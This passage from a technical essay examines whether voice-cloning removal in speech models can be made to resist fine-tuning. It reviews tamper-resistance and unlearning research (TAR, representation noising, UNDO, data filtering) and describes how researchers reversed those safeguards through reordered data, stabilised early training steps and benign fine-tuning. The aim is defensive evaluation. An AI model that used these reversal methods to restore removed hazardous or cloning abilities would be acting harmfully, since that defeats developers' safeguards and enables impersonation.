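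A complete removal might last longer for a skill than the language-model results suggest. Ten examples were enough to restore access to knowledge the model still had, but a model that was never taught to copy a clip would have no such ability to restore. The PersonaPlex team used at least 560 hours of conversation, far more than ten examples but less than 2 percent of the roughly 50,000 hours used to train VoiceBox.

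Deeb and Roger also found that facts a model learned in its original training are harder to remove than facts added by fine-tuning. Researchers sometimes test an unlearning method on facts they have just taught the model by fine-tuning, which can make the method look more robust than it is. A speech researcher could similarly teach a fixed-voice model to clone and then remove the cloning. This would take little compute, but the result might not apply to a model like VoiceBox, which learned to clone throughout its original training.

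Success is also harder to define for voices than for a language model's answers, which are either right or wrong, though a right one may be a lucky guess. A clone can partly match the target voice, and whether a SIM of 0.54 is good enough depends on the listener and the phone line.

### A fair test of reversal

A useful test would fine-tune three versions of one speech model under the same conditions: the altered model, the original with cloning intact, and a model of the same design that was trained on the same speech but only to select speakers by name, never to copy a voice from a clip. A model retrained without the blocked people's recordings can't replace the third, because it can still clone those people.

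To test adaptation to one person, the researcher would train each version on increasing amounts of that person's speech, from a few seconds to an hour, and with increasing amounts of computing. The researcher would then plot SIM on new sentences against minutes of audio, with one curve for each version, and make a second plot of SIM against processor-hours. Kim and colleagues reported two points on one of these curves. For the altered VoiceBox, SIM was 0.162 with one minute of audio and 0.735 with 15 minutes. The curve enters the same-speaker range somewhere between those points, and this part of the curve matters most to people with little public audio.

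The comparison between the altered model and the one that never cloned gives the strength of the removal, defined earlier as the cost to restore divided by the cost to build. The researcher first fixes a target, for example a SIM of at least 0.57 on the VoiceBox scale with a word error rate no more than one point above the original's. If A is the least audio with which a model reaches the target, then

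strength in audio = A(altered) / A(never cloned)

and the same formula with processor-hours gives the strength in computing. Suppose that the altered model reaches the target with 4 minutes of speech and the model that never cloned needs 16. The strength in audio is 0.25, so the altered weights save an impersonator three quarters of the recordings. A value near 1 would confirm the argument in the 2025 paper that they offer no advantage.

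Fine-tuning the original model in the same way shows the effect of the training alone. The original model can already clone the person, so its curve should start high and stay there. If the curve falls sharply after training on one minute of speech, the procedure is destroying the ability to clone, and a low score for the altered model is not evidence of protection. This comparison would show how to interpret the failed one-minute run on VoiceBox.

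To test whether zero-shot cloning returns for everyone, the researcher would train all three versions on speech from many people and measure SIM only for people whose speech was not used in that training. For a model that blocks named speakers, the test group should include some of the blocked people as well as strangers. The horizontal axis would show hours of speech or the number of speakers, instead of minutes of one victim's speech.

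Both tests should report the best result at each budget, because an attacker keeps the best attempt. They should also report the compute used for the successful run and the total for all the attempts that led to it. The first person to reverse a removal needs something closer to the total, while anyone who follows a published method needs only the compute for the successful run.

Such a study would be feasible with a small model. Training a model the size of Alania-2 takes about 210 H200 hours, so training the original and the version without cloning would take about 420 hours, and the removal would add more. Testing three versions on ten speakers, with five amounts of audio and three repeats, would require 450 adaptation runs. These would take 15 hours at two minutes each, or 450 hours at an hour each, which is about as long as training the two models.

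StyleTTS2 would be convenient for a first attempt. Lertpetchpun and colleagues say they are releasing their code and altered weights, and the original model is already public, so a successful reversal would not give impersonators anything new. For a model whose original weights are private, researchers could publish the curves and withhold the training details. Developers could still see how many minutes of speech it takes to undo a removal, and independent evaluators could check the result under an agreement.

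The test should include some people with poor recordings, because the results for NeuTTS varied so much between speakers. Listeners who know the people being cloned should also judge the best clones, preferably over a telephone.

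## Methods meant to make a removal resist fine-tuning

A developer can make a removal harder to undo by leaving less of the ability in the weights, so that users have to reteach the model more of it, or by shaping the weights so that further training works poorly. The measure of strength given earlier divides the effort needed to restore an ability by the effort needed to build it. Leaving less in the weights can raise that ratio to about 1, while making the weights hard to train could in principle push it higher.

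Researchers have tried both approaches on language models, mostly to keep them from helping with weapons, and have also tried the second on image models. Nobody appears to have published a test of either on the weights of a speech model, so any estimate of how well they would work against voice cloning is inferred from results on text and image models.

### Training against simulated attackers

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Before the model is released, TAR fine-tunes a copy as an attacker would and measures how safe the result is. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack recovers less of the removed capability, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

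The objective has two levels. At the inner level, a simulated attacker starts from the weights θ, trains on hazardous material and ends up with new weights, attack(θ). At the outer level, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

L_TAR = λ_TR · average over attacks of [ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

L_TR is low if the model is still safe after the attack, and L_retain is low if the released model still performs its ordinary tasks. The two λs set the relative weight of these terms.

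Minimising the first term exactly would mean calculating how every released weight affects the outcome of dozens of training steps, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, computes the change that would make the shifted weights safer, and applies that change to θ. For example, if an attack moves one weight from 0.5 to 0.8, and lowering the 0.8 slightly would reduce L_TR, TAR lowers the 0.5.

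Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when L_TR rewarded high entropy on hazardous text, meaning that the model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible next words, than when it rewarded large prediction errors. Rewarding large errors disrupted only the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker then recovered. With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any step.

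TAR's developers tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters. They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard that scrambles its activations on hazardous text, then ran 750 rounds of TAR with simulated attacks of 64 steps. They then tested the model against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The scores below are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where guessing gives 25. RMU is the older unlearning method that other researchers had largely reversed with ten unrelated examples.

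| Accuracy | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions, no safeguard | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Hazardous questions, TAR before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| Hazardous questions, TAR after attacks (average) | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Hazardous questions, RMU after attacks (average) | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| General questions, no safeguard | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
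| General questions, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

TAR kept the hazardous scores close to guessing but lowered general accuracy by 10.6 points on average. Developers can regain some general accuracy by accepting weaker protection. When the researchers cut λ_TR from 4 to 1 for biosecurity, general accuracy rose from 54.7 to 62.5 percent, and accuracy on hazardous questions after the attacks rose from 35.2 to 39.9 percent. The protected model could still learn harmless subjects. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and its biosecurity score by only two.

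Two related methods aim to make the released weights a poor starting point for fine-tuning. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) does this without simulating an attacker. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the method's training objective weakens the model's predictions on harmful text, preserves its abilities on harmless tasks, and pushes its activations on harmful text towards random noise, so that fine-tuning has little to build on. *IMMA* (2023) applies a two-level objective like TAR's to image generators. Its experiments cover attempts to reteach erased concepts and to adapt the model to personalised content. The second is the closest image counterpart to adapting a speech model to one person.

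### How the results change with the attack

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the published attacks on the published models. In their simplest test, they changed only the order of the training examples and ran each attack five times. The TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks on the biosecurity model failed and that the third reached about 45 percent. In the new runs, the best run of each attack exceeded 60 percent. The representation noising paper had reported that its model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but in the new tests, the best attack made the model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three learning rates.

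Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of the discrepancy to a software fault that made their tests reuse data orders from TAR's own training. After fixing it, they found that TAR consistently resisted fine-tuning for 500 steps, but that results at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the data. This fits the new runs, which lasted 1,000 steps. An earlier version of their paper, which Qi and colleagues quote, made the much stronger claim that TAR resisted 5,000 steps.

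Attacks also became more reliable when they used popular training software or slightly changed the training schedule. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works partly by making fine-tuning unstable at the start, so that the first updates are large enough to ruin the model. When they kept those early steps stable, fine-tuning recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time.

Their most damaging result was that the TAR model regained much of its biosecurity knowledge when they fine-tuned it only on the material it was supposed to keep, which shouldn't have taught it anything hazardous. After representation noising, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to bring back much of the harmful behaviour. In both cases, the training had mostly suppressed the ability rather than removing it.

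The average scores in the table also overstate TAR's resistance, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result. Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests included a successful attack that used a low-rank adapter. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands, and compare this to the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe resists an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A speech developer could make a similarly narrow claim, for example that blocked voices stay blocked through fine-tuning on 50 hours of accented speech with a named training program.

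Later work extends the criticism. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) points out that a safeguard can stop the simulated attacker from teaching an image model Van Gogh's style, but a real attacker can use other pictures, other settings or an altered copy of the released file. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about TAR and about SEAM, a newer method meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

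### Simulating an attacker who wants to clone voices

TAR's objective could be adapted to a speech model that should use only approved voices. The simulated attacker would fine-tune the model on speech from many people, each with a matching reference clip. The outer loss would then check whether the attacked model still answers a stranger's clip in an approved voice. With the two losses defined earlier for an approved list, the objective becomes

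L_speech = λ_TR · average over attacks of [ L_others(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_approved(θ)

TAR's entropy loss could carry over to a model like VALL-E, which assigns a probability to each possible next code. VoiceBox doesn't produce these probabilities, so it would need a loss like L_others.

The simulated attacker does the same thing as many legitimate users. The recordings that Kukanov and Chai used to improve two models' Singapore English would also suit someone who wants to restore zero-shot cloning. Weights that resist training on such recordings may therefore also be harder to teach the accent. TAR could allow training on economics while resisting training on biosecurity because the texts are different. Even then, Tamirisa and colleagues warn that ordinary users must keep hazardous text out of their data or risk a model that performs poorly. A user who wants a new accent can't exclude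 the risky material in the same way, because it is the accented recordings they need.

The developer could try to allow legitimate fine-tuning by resisting only training that pairs a clip with speech in the same voice. Users could still teach the model an accent using named speakers and no clips, as Kukanov and Chai did with one version of CosyVoice. To keep such training effective, the developer would add a third term that rewards good results after simulated legitimate training. But a user who can add a named speaker can also add a victim as one, so users could still adapt the model to one person's voice.

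The conflict is smaller when the developer wants to block only a few named people, because someone adding an accent doesn't need those voices. The simulated attack could then be ordinary further training, like the 10,000 steps that brought back the first speaker's voice in VoiceBox, and the outer loss would measure whether the blocked voices had returned. This is probably the most promising use of TAR for speech, since it would protect against restoring the voices by accident without having to stop a determined attacker. Qi and colleagues consider such limited protection worthwhile.

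This training could still take a lot of compute. TAR simulated attacks of 64 steps, and a 10,000-step run is much longer, although steps in different models aren't equivalent. Tamirisa and colleagues compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and found that training against longer attacks made the resistance last longer. The developer would also need recordings of the blocked people throughout the process.

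### Teaching the wanted behaviour to a fresh network

A developer can discard the old weights instead of making them harder to train. In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this keeps an unwanted ability from passing to the student.

Researchers trained a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean. They also trained a model of the same design on English alone, to represent the ideal result of removing Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost indistinguishable, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model picked up the language much faster than the English-only one. A third model,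 which started from random weights and learned from the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

The two students had the same teacher and behaved almost identically before the fine-tuning, so the difference must come from their starting weights. A speech model could therefore match an ideal fixed-voice model on every SIM and WER test and still be much easier to turn back into a cloner.

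A developer wouldn't normally have an ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Their students still relearned much more slowly than the teachers did, and some came close to the ideal. How well a student resisted relearning also depended on the quality of its teacher. In a second task, models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. A teacher treated with RMU scored 62 percent on the wanted problems and 6.8 percent on the unwanted ones, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for a teacher treated with a better method, and the RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well.

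Training a student from scratch costs a lot of computing, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It starts with the unlearned model, damages all its weights and then repairs the damage by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.20, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the weight. In the experiments, α also mattered more than β.

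The researchers measured robustness by comparing performance on the unwanted task, P, after fine-tuning:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P_unlearned is the score of a model with unlearning alone, and P_filtered is the score of one trained without the unwanted material. For example, if the first model relearns to 80 percent accuracy, the second to 20 percent, and the UNDO model to 35 percent, the UNDO model's robustness is (35 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.75.

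More damage made the removal more robust but took longer to repair. In the language task, the relationship was roughly linear, while in arithmetic, robustness improved meaningfully only once α reached about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the compute, and the developer had to label only 0.01 percent of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

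The evidence for UNDO is weaker on a realistic model. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with two billion parameters, the model relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly. But its general test score fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between safety and general ability. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the short repair, which used only 0.015 percent as much data as the model's original training. They may be right, but the clearest gains were in small models with neatly separated tasks, tested against fine-tuning attacks of at most 500 steps.

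### A student with no input for clips

A speech developer could go further than changing the starting weights by also removing the student's input for a reference clip. The teacher would be a good cloning model that speaks only in approved voices, and the student would start from random weights and receive only the text and the name of a voice. The student would have no way to read a clip and no training in copying one. This should remove cloning much more deeply than fine-tuning a cloning model to a fixed set of voices.

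Training the student on the teacher's speech would also ease the shortage of recordings that makes it hard to train a model on a few actors. The teacher can generate any amount of speech in an actor's voice, including rare words and long conversations the actor never recorded. The student would also learn the teacher's mistakes, and its training data would include whispering or hesitation only if the developer got the teacher to produce them.

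UNDO seems less suitable here. If the student starts from partly damaged cloning weights, some of the general rule for copying voices may survive. In a model like Voxtral, the developer can't target the damage at the voice because the same layers also produce the words. The saving of 20 to 40 percent over full retraining may not be worth that risk. A developer could check by fine-tuning two students on speech from many people, one started from fresh weights and one made with UNDO, and comparing how soon each learns to clone strangers.

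Even a student model trained from scratch could still learn one person's voice through fine-tuning. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), a paper about protecting recordings, describes VITS as a speech model that people can fine-tune but that has no zero-shot cloning. According to the paper, fine-tuning-based models generally need a few minutes of speech to copy someone well. This suggests that an impersonator could adapt a model even if it can't clone a voice from a clip. A student trained on only a few approved voices might need more audio, but nobody has measured how much.

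### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

The other way to leave no trace of an ability is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to exclude documents related to biological threats. Their strict filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the total compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

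They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) over 10,000 steps. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. The comparison doesn't include TAR, which the researchers left out as needing too much compute and being delicate. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that redirects a model's activations on harmful text, but it didn't improve the filtered models' biosecurity scores.

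O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the main obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 specialised documents from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

Filtering also has limits that more data would not fix. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking reduced this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then gave it the passage with the question. Filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably make a model resistant to toxic behaviour either. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents,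 but not for general tendencies.

### Why filtering suits facts better than voices

Each of these limits is more serious for speech. A reference clip supplies what the filter removed, just as the passage with the answer does. Filtering out one person's recordings therefore achieves almost nothing, as Kim and colleagues found when they retrained VoiceBox without ten people's recordings. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning the model and then supplying the information defeated every safeguard. Those are also the normal steps for using a restored cloning model, which is fine-tuned to bring cloning back and then given a reference clip.

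To keep a model from learning to clone voices, a developer has to filter much more than 8 or 9 percent of the data, because nearly every speaker contributes to that skill. The VoiceBox model in those experiments was trained on about 50,000 hours of speech from some 7,000 people. If each person had contributed the same amount, keeping 50 approved speakers would leave about 360 hours, less than 1 percent of the data. The model would then have the same loss of range as one trained on a few actors.

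The data obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues count on would hardly exist for voice cloning either, because ordinary speech is enough to teach it. PersonaPlex gained the ability with 48 processor-hours of training, similar to the 34 used in each *Deep Ignorance* attack. Resistance to a budget of that size might therefore not be enough for speech, though the models and tasks are too different for a close comparison.

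A developer could instead keep all the speakers in the training data but stop pairing each clip with speech in the same voice. The model would learn thousands of voices, each labeled by name or number, and the public release would list only the approved ones. This might preserve most of the quality, but the model would still be able to produce thousands of voices, which should make it easier to adapt to another one.

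Removing the reference clips may not be enough for a model that generates sound codes one after another. When such a model predicts the end of a recording, it has already received the beginning, so the recording acts as its own reference clip. VALL-E clones a voice this way, by continuing a recording of it. Giving the model the speaker's name reduces its need to rely on the earlier sound, but the model can still do so. The developer would have to test whether the finished model continues a stranger's speech in the stranger's voice.

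Another idea is to teach the model to ignore clips by pairing them with the wrong voices from the start of training. O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar approach with text, adding false documents about biological threats to the final training stage. They found no convincing improvement over filtering, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, which they suspect happened because the documents made the models more familiar with the subject. Mismatched clips could have a similar drawback, because the model would need an input for clips, which a user could later retrain.

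### Resisting adaptation to one person

A student model distilled from scratch, or a model trained on carefully filtered data, might be unable to do zero-shot cloning, but an impersonator could still fine-tune it on one victim's voice. To prevent that, a developer has to make the model hard to fine-tune on any new voice.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, try to block all unauthorised fine-tuning of a language model. Early in training, their method selects a small part of the network and concentrates most of the learning there. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps secret the mask, the list of which weights belong to that part. Someone who fine-tunes without the mask changes many of the wrong weights and gains little. The researchers report that the released models keep their original abilities and resist fine-tuning on a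 wide range of tasks. They also report that the size of the selected part controls how strongly the models resist.

For speech, this method would hinder both impersonators and people adding an accent, so it wouldn't need to tell them apart. The developer would have to add languages and accents itself, or share the mask with partners it trusts. A leaked mask could presumably undo the protection in every downloaded copy. The method also doesn't remove existing abilities, so it would have to start with a model that can't clone a voice from a clip. Wang and colleagues tested only language models, and the history of TAR is a good reason to wait for outsiders to try to break the method before relying on it.

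People can also make their recordings less useful for training. *SafeSpeech* (2025) alters a recording in ways listeners can't notice before its owner publishes it, to try to prevent speech models from learning the voice. The paper reports that the protection works on models with different designs, resists attempts to get around it and can run during a live talk. Like the noise that misleads speaker encoders, it can't protect recordings that are already public.

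Such protection might still be more useful alongside a model that lacks zero-shot cloning. If an impersonator needs several minutes of unprotected speech rather than a few seconds, it would be harder to find enough from a private person who protects new recordings.
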